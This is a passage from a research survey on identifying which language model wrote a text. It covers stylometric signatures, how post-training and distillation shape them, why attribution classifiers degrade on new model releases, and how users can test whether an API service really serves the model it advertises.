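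Lower variation within each model can also make attribution easier. Suppose that a measure of style follows a bell curve for each of two models, with averages one unit apart and a standard deviation of one unit. Using this measure alone, the best possible test identifies the right model 69% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to half a unit, accuracy rises to 84%. If the averages then move to half a unit apart, accuracy returns to 69%. The models' averages can therefore get closer without making the models harder to tell apart, as long as the variation within each model shrinks at the same rate.

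In Qiu and colleagues' data, two changes together made models easier to tell apart. On their measure of how common a model's words are, the average distance within a model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the distance between models rose from 0.138 to 0.183.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested attribution directly while models' output was losing variety. They had three copies of the same model talk to each other for 1,000 rounds without a set topic or task, and ran three such conversations with each of five models: Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra. The copies kept using new words, but the effective number of topics, which measures how widely the text is spread across subjects, fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

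Kong and colleagues had already trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of messages from separate 200-round conversations. They used it, without further training, to identify the model behind each round of the long conversations. It was right 97.42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 93.0% in the first 200 rounds and 99.0% in the last 200. That increase may be chance, because the probability it gave to the correct model changed only slightly, and the change varied between conversations. But there was no sign that attribution became harder as the conversations went on.

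The likely reason is that each model narrowed towards partly different subjects. For example, DeepSeek-V3's language moved towards collectivism, while Phi-4's moved towards individualism. Because the experiment set no topic, the classifier may have recognised each model's usual subjects instead of its style, and it might do worse if every model had to write about the same topic. The experiment shows that models can become more repetitive without becoming more alike, but it does not test what happens when their content converges.

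### What kind of convergence would defeat attribution?

Attribution becomes impossible only if the total variation distance between the models' complete distributions of answers is close to zero. The models would have to match in content, wording, length and formatting, because one reliable difference is enough for a classifier to tell them apart. They would also have to combine these features in the same way. For example, two models might write long answers equally often and use headings equally often, but a classifier could still distinguish them if one put headings in its long answers and the other in its short ones.

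Models can be nearly impossible to tell apart from a single, very short answer. If two models both answer "oak" 95% of the time, the total variation distance between their answers is at most 0.05, so an investigator who sees one answer can name the right model at most 52.5% of the time. But an investigator who can choose the questions can ask one that the models answer differently. Asked to name a cheese, Claude Fable 5 said gouda in all eight attempts, while the usual answer was cheddar. Parikh also found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their general tendency to avoid common ones would predict.

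*One Token Is Enough* (2026) used such differences to fingerprint 165 models from one-token answers to ten tasks in four languages. Its equal error rate was 7.3%, meaning that at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, the test rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. With about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. Models that agree on most simple questions can therefore still be identified from their answers to a set of them.

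No study described so far has observed full convergence in ordinary text from different developers' models, and the closest cases are partial. Geng and colleagues found Claude Haiku 4.5 less distinctive than its predecessor, but their classifiers still separated it from each rival at well above chance. The judges that mistook Kimi K3 for Claude had no labelled samples of Kimi K3's writing, so a classifier trained on both models might still separate them.

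## Where does a model's signature come from?

Most of a model's signature seems to consist of habits of wording and layout that it acquires in training, especially in post-training. A model does not have to lose these habits to become more capable. Better models would be harder to recognise if models were recognisable mainly by their mistakes. Training on another model's outputs is a greater threat to the signature, because it can replace one model's habits with another's.

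### Words, layout and content

Sun and colleagues altered their texts to remove one kind of clue at a time, then trained a new classifier on each altered set. They did this for the five chat models, the four smaller post-trained models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), and the base versions of those four. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases, translations and summaries.

| What the classifier saw | Five chat models | Four smaller models | Their base versions |
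|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Formatting without words | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
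| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

Word choice alone identifies the chat model 88.9% of the time, even when the words are shuffled. Some of the most useful words are very common. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. A simple classifier that counted only words and two-word phrases was right 85.5% of the time. Its cues included "certainly" and "such as" for ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Many of these phrases come at the start of an answer, which helps explain why the first token alone identifies the chat model about half the time.

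To test layout alone, Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only bold and italic type, headings, lists and code blocks. The classifier still identified the chat model 73.1% of the time. ChatGPT often put the key point of each list item in bold, for example, while many of Claude's answers had no bold type or headings at all. Either word choice or layout is often sufficient to identify a model, so removing one reduces accuracy only slightly. A developer that removed its model's distinctive formatting would still leave a strong signature in the wording.

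The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret, because a translation can keep the original's layout, length and order of points, and a paraphrase can also keep many of its words. Accuracy for the chat models stayed above 91% even after GPT-4o mini had changed the wording, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the signature also lies in the content of the answers. The summaries are a better test of content because they reduce every answer to one paragraph. Accuracy on them fell to 58.1%, so content helps identify a model, but much less than wording does.

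These scores are also higher than an investigator could usually expect for rewritten text, because each classifier trained on thousands of texts that GPT-4o mini had altered in the same way as the test texts. An investigator may not know whether or how someone has altered a text.

A model's signature seems to come mostly from training rather than from the settings used to generate the text. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model answer the same prompts with four methods of choosing the next word. A classifier could tell any two methods apart at most 59.6% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. It identified which of five temperatures between 0 and 1 had produced an answer 37.9% of the time, versus 20% for guessing. The differences between models are much larger than these differences between settings.

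### What post-training adds

Base models already have recognisable habits. Even models that Suzuki and colleagues trained to differ only in their random seed were slightly distinguishable. But all the base models in the table above are harder to tell apart than their post-trained versions, partly because base models mostly write plain text. Formatting alone identified the right base model only 38.5% of the time, compared with 77.7% for post-trained models.

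Post-training also seems to make word choice more distinctive. When the words were shuffled, accuracy was 68.3% for the base models and 88.9% for the post-trained ones. Both gaps may again be partly due to the base and post-trained models receiving different prompts.

Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for detection, running their typographic detector, with whitespace removed, on the base and post-trained versions of five models. The average AUROC was 0.771 for the base versions and 0.917 for the post-trained ones. It rose most for OLMo 3, from 0.709 to 0.958, and for Gemma 4, from 0.754 to 0.963. It barely changed for Llama 2, the oldest of the five (0.810 before post-training and 0.804 after). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chat format of 2023 added little visible structure to Llama 2's answers.

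Some of the formatting that post-training adds is common to many chatbots, so it helps detect AI-written text but not attribute it to a particular model. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on the typography of GPT-4o mini alone, and the detector still had an AUROC between 0.848 and 0.972 on later leading models, including those of other developers.

Qiu and colleagues studied which stage of post-training produces which habits by comparing two models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each of three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for answers that a program can check.

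The two models' answers became more alike in content at each training stage. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The answers also became more similar in their sentence-by-sentence content and exact wording.

Their form changed less uniformly. Many differences in form became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. By the end of the last stage, the models differed even more in their use of headings and in their opening and closing phrases, but less in how heavily they used lists. The difference in vocabulary variety grew during preference training and then shrank.

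The same training can therefore make two models' answers more alike in content but easier to tell apart by form, as Qiu and colleagues also found across model generations. However, the comparison here covers only one pair of models, both from the Allen Institute for AI, so other developers' post-training may have different effects.

### Does the shared content come from pretraining?

Post-training may create much of the difference in form between models, but their similarity in content may arise earlier. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn this similarity in pretraining and that post-training only brings it out. They also studied OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, but measured how similar each model's repeated answers were to one another. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most of the 100 open-ended requests, and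 the later stages raised it only modestly.

To test whether the fine-tuning data caused this, they trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. They then asked it for 100 metaphors about each of five other topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). None of the training metaphors used these topics or the images the researchers expected the model to produce. For every topic except hope, one image was still clearly the most common, and the model had probably learned it in pretraining.

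The researchers then added one metaphor about each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image that was already the model's most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers, depending on the topic. When the metaphor used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%. When the training data compared time to a sandwich, the model did not adopt the comparison, and its most common image for time was a river.

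Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a model's preferences but not introduce new ones. But their model did learn an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. A developer's fine-tuning data may repeat an opening phrase or a list format in thousands of examples, which could easily teach a model a new habit.

They also found strong preferences in base models with no fine-tuning. They began each prompt with "Sure! Happy to help." to imitate a chatbot's reply, then let the model complete a metaphor. The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared in 100 attempts.

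| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models favoured the same metaphors for doubt and language, which supports the idea that pretraining makes models alike. But pretraining can also make them differ, as their metaphors for time show. OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of its answers, so it chose a river in at most 15%, while Llama chose a river in 87%. The total variation distance (TV) between their answers is therefore at least 0.72, which means an investigator deciding between these two models could be right at least 86% of the time from one metaphor.

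Such preferences may not survive post-training, since the favourite image for some topics changed between the base and chatbot versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The experiments also cover only small models and one kind of task. They provide good evidence that some shared content predates post-training, but little evidence about habits of form.

### Learning another model's habits

Sun and colleagues used distillation to test how much of a model's signature comes from its training examples. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

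They also did the reverse, fine-tuning one copy of Qwen's base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the fine-tuning examples influenced the signature far more than the base model did.

Ko and colleagues tested whether an investigator could use this to identify an unknown teacher. Their attribution method, ATLAS, adapts a language model separately to the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, then compares how probable a text is under each version. They applied it to six public student models whose makers had named the teacher, to widely used models with no officially stated teacher, and to two comparison models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, that nobody has reported to be distilled from these families.

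The table's last column gives the share of texts for which none of the three adapted versions did better than the original language model. ATLAS still assigned these texts to the closest family, so the preceding three columns add up to about 100%.

| Model | Stated teacher | GPT | Claude | Gemini | No good match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student based on Qwen3 8B | GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
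| Student based on Llama 3.1 8B | GPT | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Student based on Qwen3.5 27B | Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Student based on Qwen3.5 4B | Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Student based on Qwen3 30B | Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Student based on Qwen3 8B | Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | – | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
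| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | – | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Falcon3 7B | – | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite 3.0 8B | – | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |

ATLAS matched all six students to the right teacher, which would happen by chance once in 729 tries. Two of the students share the same base model, Qwen3 8B, and ATLAS matched one to GPT and the other to Gemini, so it was not just recognising the base model.

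Four of the widely used models resembled one family about as strongly as the known students did, but Ko and colleagues do not assume that these four were distilled. ATLAS had to choose one of three families, and when it misclassifies newer text, it tends to choose Claude. When trained on older versions of five families and tested on newer ones, it attributed 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's to Claude. The two comparison models had many more texts with no good match, but they are small models from 2024, so they cannot show how ATLAS would classify a recent model that learned nothing from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

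A model can also resemble Claude and still have a style of its own. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed most of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot. ATLAS could not have done so, because Moonshot was not on its list.

### Are the newest open-weight models copies?

The case for distillation is stronger for Kimi K3, the next Kimi release. Fable 5.2 had recognised the two releases before it but attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude. A judge might name Claude only because it does not recognise the real source, so Desai and colleagues examined the judges' reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had also attributed most texts from the much older Kimi K2 to Claude, but they cited few of Claude's typical traits. For K3's texts they cited many more, including dry wit, endings that return to the opening, and dashes with spaces around them.

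The judges found the same kind of resemblance to Claude in Zhipu's GLM-5.3. They found several of GPT's traits in Qwen3.8 Max, MiniMax M3 and xAI's Grok 4.7. Desai and colleagues also compared the texts stylometrically, without relying on any judge's knowledge, and saw the same shifts towards Claude and GPT. The shifts remained when the researchers removed the dense style that recent models share.

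Public statements about distillation fit many of these results. Desai and colleagues cite reports by Anthropic that Moonshot ran a campaign to distil Claude between May and July 2026, and that Zhipu ran one for 17 days in June and July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. US agencies say in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled both Claude and GPT-5. Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. His testimony is the only admission by a company that trained a student model, and the other statements are accusations, some of them from a competitor.

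If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, distillation doesn't always replace a model's style. Anthropic says that Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen3.5 through 3.7, using more exchanges with Claude than any other developer did. Yet Fable 5.2 recognised most texts from Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. A student model might, for example, learn to write code from a teacher's answers without learning to write essays like the teacher.

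### Why resemblance is not proof

A model can also come to resemble another that its developer never queried. The web now contains a lot of text written by popular chatbots, and public training sets such as UltraChat consist of chatbot conversations. A developer who trains a model on this material may pass on some of those chatbots' habits. Two developers might also independently reward the same style because users like it.

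Resemblance also doesn't show which model learned from which. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on texts from five of six models, then checked which of the five the omitted model's texts most resembled. When they left out ChatGPT, the classifier attributed 55.9% of its texts to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT in this test, came out months before Phi-4, so it cannot have learned from Phi-4. To establish distillation, an investigator would need other evidence, such as release dates, records of large numbers of queries, or a sudden change in style between releases.

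Distillation makes a student harder to distinguish from its teacher, but it can make the student easier to distinguish from unrelated models. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between a teacher and a rival model is 0.9, and the TV between the teacher and its student is 0.2. By the triangle inequality, the student is at least 0.7 from the rival, so the best possible test can tell those two apart at least 85% of the time. No test can tell the student from the teacher more than 60% of the time. A second student equally close to the teacher is at most 0.4 from the first, so no test can tell the two students apart more than 70% of the time. An investigator who matched a text to the teacher's style could probably rule out the rival, but would still have to consider every model trained on the teacher's outputs.

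## Why do attribution systems fail on new releases?

An attribution system can correctly identify the source of nearly every text from the model versions in its training data and still misattribute a quarter of the texts from newer versions. The newer versions may have lost their fingerprints, or they may have new ones that were absent from the training data. The evidence favours new fingerprints, but no experiment has settled this for attribution.

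### Training on one version, testing on the next

Ko and colleagues designed MAABench to measure this loss. A classifier trains only on the oldest of four versions from each model family and is then tested on the three later ones.

| Family | Training version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
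| Mistral | Small 2501 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small 2603 |
| Llama | 3 70B | 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B, 4 Scout |

All the models received the same prompts, which gave only a few details, such as a headline or a product's name and rating. They had to write 90 to 220 words of prose without headings or lists, so a classifier could not rely on formatting. The training texts were news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. A separate test kept the old model versions but switched to patent abstracts and forum questions, and its prompts told the models to write as a patent specialist or a forum member. The hardest test changed both the versions and the kind of writing.

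| Method | Familiar versions and writing | New kinds of writing | New versions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 99.51% | 94.69% | 70.60% | 63.32% |
| La Cava and Tagarelli | 99.50% | 94.89% | 70.20% | 63.48% |
| Sun and colleagues | 99.56% | 95.04% | 71.98% | 65.27% |
| ATLAS | 99.72% | 97.97% | 84.30% | 74.27% |

Random guessing would score 20%. Of the earlier methods, the one from Sun and colleagues performed best on new versions. New kinds of writing reduced its accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while new versions reduced it by almost 28. What the method learned about GPT-5 from news articles applied better to GPT-5's patent abstracts than to news articles by GPT-5's successors.

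### How ATLAS works

An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the model families in its training texts, which may be a quirk that the next version lacks. ATLAS, which Ko and colleagues also used to match distilled models to their teachers, instead learns to predict how each family writes.

ATLAS starts from an open language model, Qwen2.5 7B, and leaves its weights unchanged. For each of five families, it trains a small set of extra weights that make the model better at predicting that family's texts, which produces five lightly adapted copies of the model. The extra weights for all five families total 0.33% of the model's size. To attribute a text, ATLAS runs it through all five copies and records the probability each copy gives to every token.

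The obvious next step would be to multiply each copy's probabilities and choose the family with the highest product. But then a single token that one copy considers very unlikely can outweigh all the others. ATLAS therefore limits each token's influence. For family k and token t, it calculates

r(k,t) = product over every other family j of [min(p(k,t) / p(j,t), 1)]^(1/T)

where p(k,t) is the probability that family k's copy gives to the token. The score is 1 if no other copy gives the token a higher probability, and it falls towards 0 as other copies predict the token better. T controls how strongly the score reacts to such differences. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over four values of T (1, 2, 4 and 8), then picks the family with the highest average.

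Suppose that a text has three tokens and could come from family A or family B. The scores below are for T = 1.

| Token | Probability under A | Probability under B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |
| All three | 0.00008 (product) | 0.0005 (product) | 0.67 (average) | 0.50 (average) |

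A's copy predicts the first two tokens better, but the third is a word that A's old version rarely used. Multiplying the probabilities makes the text 6.25 times as likely under B as under A. The capped scores favour A, by 0.67 to 0.50 for T = 1 and by 0.75 to 0.72 when averaged over all four values of T. In a text of 200 tokens, one surprising word can change a family's average by at most 1/200. Capping the scores helps when a new version uses a few new words but keeps most of its family's habits.

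With 10,000 training texts per family, capping raised ATLAS's accuracy on new versions from 78.2% to 82.8% but made almost no difference on familiar versions. The best ordinary classifier scored 68.8% with the same amount of training text, so most of ATLAS's advantage comes from modelling how each family writes rather than from capping. Trained on only 1,000 texts per family, ATLAS scored 80.1% on new versions, while none of the earlier methods reached 73% with 30 times as many.

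### Which texts does it get wrong?

ATLAS and the classifier from La Cava and Tagarelli both became less accurate as releases got further from the version used for training. On GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest GPT model in the test, ATLAS no longer had an advantage.

ATLAS attributed 32.5% of newer Gemini texts and 13.7% of newer GPT texts to Claude. Each family wrote a fifth of the texts, so these two kinds of error make up about 59% of its mistakes on new versions. When the kind of writing also changed, it attributed 52.5% of the Gemini texts and 24.2% of the GPT texts to Claude. ATLAS still recognised more than 92% of Claude's own texts, but at most 68% of the texts it attributed to Claude were really by Claude, and at most 57% when the kind of writing was also new.

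The choice of training versions may explain this. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the five, came out in February 2026, months after GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If models released in 2026 share a style, only Claude's texts in the training data would have had it, and ATLAS could have learned to treat it as a sign of Claude.

Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, found evidence that models of the same generation share a style. They compared essays by six models from a 2024 collection with essays that six mostly newer models wrote from the same prompts in 2026. Using the 150 most common words in the essays on health misinformation, they looked for the combination of word frequencies that varied most across the texts. This combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and closely followed the models' generation. All six models from the 2024 collection fell on one side of this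 scale, and five of the other six fell on the opposite side. The exception, Mistral Nemo, was released in 2024. The older models preferred formal words such as "individuals" and "professionals", while the newer ones wrote more directly and used "because", "truth" and "not" more often.

A newer Gemini text might therefore resemble a 2026 Claude text more than it resembles an older Gemini text. To test this, someone could train ATLAS on model versions released at about the same time and see whether it still tended to misattribute text to Claude.

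### A stale classifier or a vanishing signal?

A classifier based on contractions such as "don't" can become outdated even as contractions become more useful for telling model families apart. In the essays that Rudnicka and Juzek studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku used about 2,600 contractions per million words, and its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, used about 30,600. The highest rate among the 2024 models was 5,500, for Llama 3.1 70B, so an investigator who matched texts to the closest 2024 rate would attribute Haiku 4.5's essays to Llama. Yet contractions had become a much better way to tell Claude from GPT. Claude 3.5 Haiku used them 2.4 times as often as GPT-4o, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used them 25 times as often as GPT-5.4 Mini.

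MAABench doesn't include the control needed to separate the two explanations. That control would retrain ATLAS on the newest version of each family, using the same prompts and the same amount of text, and then test it on other texts from those versions. If ATLAS scored close to its original 99.7%, its lower score on new versions came from outdated training data. If it scored closer to 84%, the families had become harder to tell apart.

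The score would probably be much closer to 99.7%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were already highly capable models, and every trained classifier in the table told the five training versions apart almost perfectly. A vanishing signal could explain the loss only if these differences had shrunk sharply within three releases. ATLAS also scored 12 points higher on the new versions than the method from Sun and colleagues, without any examples of those versions. Because ATLAS found the signal in the same texts, a missing signal cannot explain nearly half of that method's 28-point loss. Claude Fable 5.2, which needed no training examples, almost always named the right developer for texts by the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

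The control might still show that some families have become harder to attribute. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less distinctive than its predecessor when both edited scientific abstracts, even for classifiers trained on its output. A family could also become harder to distinguish from another if its newest version was trained on the other family's outputs.

### What happens when detectors are retrained

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) ran this control for detection in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*. They had 23 model versions, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. For each version, they trained some detectors on its rewrites and others only on rewrites by the same developer's earlier versions. They set every detector to flag 1% of human-written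 abstracts.

Detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on earlier versions still caught more than 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. For the other two, they caught only 26.6% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open-weight Meta model. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%, so its rewrites had detectable features that the older detectors had not learned.

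Detectors trained on any of the three GPT-5.6 models also failed on the older GPT-4, catching at most 0.2% of its rewrites. The failure in both directions suggests that the models' writing patterns changed rather than faded. If newer models simply wrote more like people, a detector that can recognise them should easily recognise GPT-4's cruder writing.

The changes were mostly in vocabulary. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies between each pair of versions and found that detectors transferred worse when the frequencies differed more, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from their nearest predecessors. The time between releases mattered less. A detector trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, released about two years later.

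*SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detectors for mathematical writing, found a similar pattern with even newer models. Its detectors did clearly worse on text from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while the researchers were preparing the paper. After retraining on a small amount of text from both models, one detector caught 65% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs, up from 27%, at a very strict limit on false positives. Its performance did not fully recover, either because the sample was too small or because the new proofs contain less signal.

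Detectors in MAABench hardly lost any accuracy on new versions. ATLAS and the four earlier methods that Ko and colleagues trained on the benchmark all kept an AUROC of at least 0.998 at separating human from machine text. Their training data already included GPT-5, so they did not face the version change on which the OpenAI detectors failed. They could also rely on features that all five families share, which do not help tell the families apart. This may be why attribution declined so much faster on the same texts.

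### Does a typographic fingerprint age?

Zhang and colleagues tested how well typographic patterns transfer between models. They trained a separate detector on each of 17 models, using 2,000 of its texts and 2,000 human posts with the whitespace removed. They then tested each detector on all the other models. The detector trained on GPT-4o mini, which worked well on later leading models, had an AUROC of only 0.593 to 0.682 on models released before 2024. A detector trained on Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.969 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 0.301 on OPT-IML, the oldest model. A score below 0.5 means the detector usually rated OPT-IML's texts as more human than the human posts.

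The paper's results section reports that detectors lose accuracy sharply on older models but only mildly on newer ones. Its limitations section describes the same results differently and warns that detectors trained on older models "lose power on newer ones" and will need periodic retraining.

Detectors trained on newer models tended to have higher average scores on the other models, with a peak of 0.757 for the detector trained on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025. Every other model in the test is newer than OPT-IML, so the low average for OPT-IML's detector shows that it transferred poorly to newer models. Detectors trained from mid-2024 onwards had an easier task because later chatbots kept many of the same formatting habits. The decline was therefore mild while formatting was fairly stable, and could become steeper if developers changed how their chatbots format answers.

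### Adding new models without starting again

Retraining a classifier from scratch requires all the old texts as well as the new ones. If the maintainer trains it further on only the new model's texts, it tends to get worse at recognizing text from the older models. *When New Generators Arrive* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proposes RidgeFT, a method that avoids both problems.

RidgeFT first trains a neural network to distinguish an initial set of sources, then freezes it. The network turns each text into a list of numbers. RidgeFT scales down the directions in which texts from the same source vary most, since these often reflect topic or length, and expands the result into 4,096 features using fixed random weights. It then uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate how much each feature should count towards each source:

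W = (A + λI)⁻¹B

A contains totals of the products of every pair of features, B contains each source's feature totals, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Weights in A and B make sources with few texts count as much as those with many. Because both are built from sums, the system only has to add a new model's totals and solve the equation again to include that model. It can discard the texts once it has the totals.

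In the main tests, RidgeFT started with five sources, counting human writers as one, and then added a sixth. Its average F1 score was 0.886, against 0.849 for the best earlier method. It scored 0.902 on the original sources and 0.804 on the new one. An update took a few seconds, while retraining the full network on about 94,000 texts took about 50 minutes. In one test, cutting the new model's training texts to 5% of the usual number hardly changed the overall score.

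The frozen network becomes less suitable as more models arrive. In a test that added four models in order of release, F1 fell from 0.956 with four sources to 0.795 with eight, and F1 for the last model added was only 0.702. In another test, F1 fell from 0.965 with six sources to 0.779 with 18. Some of this decline would happen with any classifier as the number of sources grows, but Sun, Liao and colleagues nevertheless recommend retraining the network periodically. The models in their tests date from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how well RidgeFT would work after a change as large as the one at GPT-5.

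### How much upkeep does this require?

The study by Nakajima and Mizuno includes 14 OpenAI versions from just over three years, a rate of roughly one every three months, not counting the smaller models released alongside them. A system covering five families with similar schedules would face about 20 new versions a year.

Collecting examples would be fairly easy. With 20 versions a year and 1,000 texts of 200 words for each, the system would need about 4 million words a year. Zhang and colleagues used even fewer examples, 470 per model, for their main typographic detector. If each full retraining takes 50 minutes, as it did for the small network behind RidgeFT, 20 retrainings would take about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

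Delay is a bigger problem. If a maintainer needs two weeks after each release to collect texts, retrain and test, the classifier would lack each family's newest version about 15% of the time. If the five families release at unrelated times, it would lack at least one of the newest versions about 57% of the time. People also start using a new model on the day it comes out, so the first texts to investigate arrive before the classifier is updated.

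Not every release requires retraining the detector. *M4* (2023) found that a detector trained on ChatGPT's output from March 2023 still worked on its output from September. Nakajima and Mizuno suggest comparing a new version's vocabulary with that of earlier versions to decide which releases need a new check. A maintainer should also sample models between releases, since a service's behaviour might change while the model's name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) looks for such changes by sending identical prompts to one dated version of GPT-4.1 several months apart.

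The old versions also have to stay in the training data, because people keep using them and old texts remain in circulation, so the task gets harder over time. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged any abstract that at least one detector flagged, the false positive rate rose from about 1% to 11.9%. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 versions had a false positive rate of 0.8%, but it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though the mixture included some of them.

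## Can a user tell whether a service runs the model it advertises?

A user can usually detect that a service has replaced the advertised model with one from another family, and the check often costs less than a dollar. Closely related models and compressed copies of the advertised model are harder to detect, especially when the service uses them for only some requests. Honest services choose settings that change a model's output, so unusual output does not prove that the service has replaced the model.

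Checking a service is in some ways easier than attributing a text of unknown origin. The service names its model, so the user has only one claim to test and can collect fresh reference answers from that model instead of relying on an outdated classifier. The user can also choose the questions.

### What does the user have to test?

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats model substitution as a statistical problem. The advertised model gives each possible answer y to a prompt x with probability P(y|x). The service's answers come from a distribution Q(y|x), which the user cannot see. The user has to decide from samples whether Q equals P for the prompts that matter.

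A provider that advertises a 70-billion-parameter model could instead serve an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, an older release, or a model from another family. It could also serve a quantised copy, which stores each parameter with fewer bits and so needs less memory. The usual motive is to cut costs, but a provider might also redirect requests when the advertised model is overloaded.

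A provider can also swap the model on only some requests. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is then the share of swapped requests multiplied by the TV for a full swap. For example, if the TV between the substitute and the advertised model is 0.9, a single answer is usually enough to tell them apart. But when the substitute handles only 10% of requests, the TV falls to 0.09, and no test on a single answer can have an AUROC above 0.59.

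Asking the model for its name is the simplest check, but it is unreliable. Pasquini and colleagues found while developing LLMmap that few models could correctly name themselves. Qwen2 7B named DeepMind as its maker, and SOLAR called itself GPT-3, probably because its training data included text from OpenAI's models. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt, the hidden instructions added to each conversation. Even correct answers rarely identify more than the model's family. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or compression, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

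A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send them to the real model, while using the substitute for everything else.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a set of answers from the service with a set from a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. They then average these counts within each set and between the two sets:

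difference = similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

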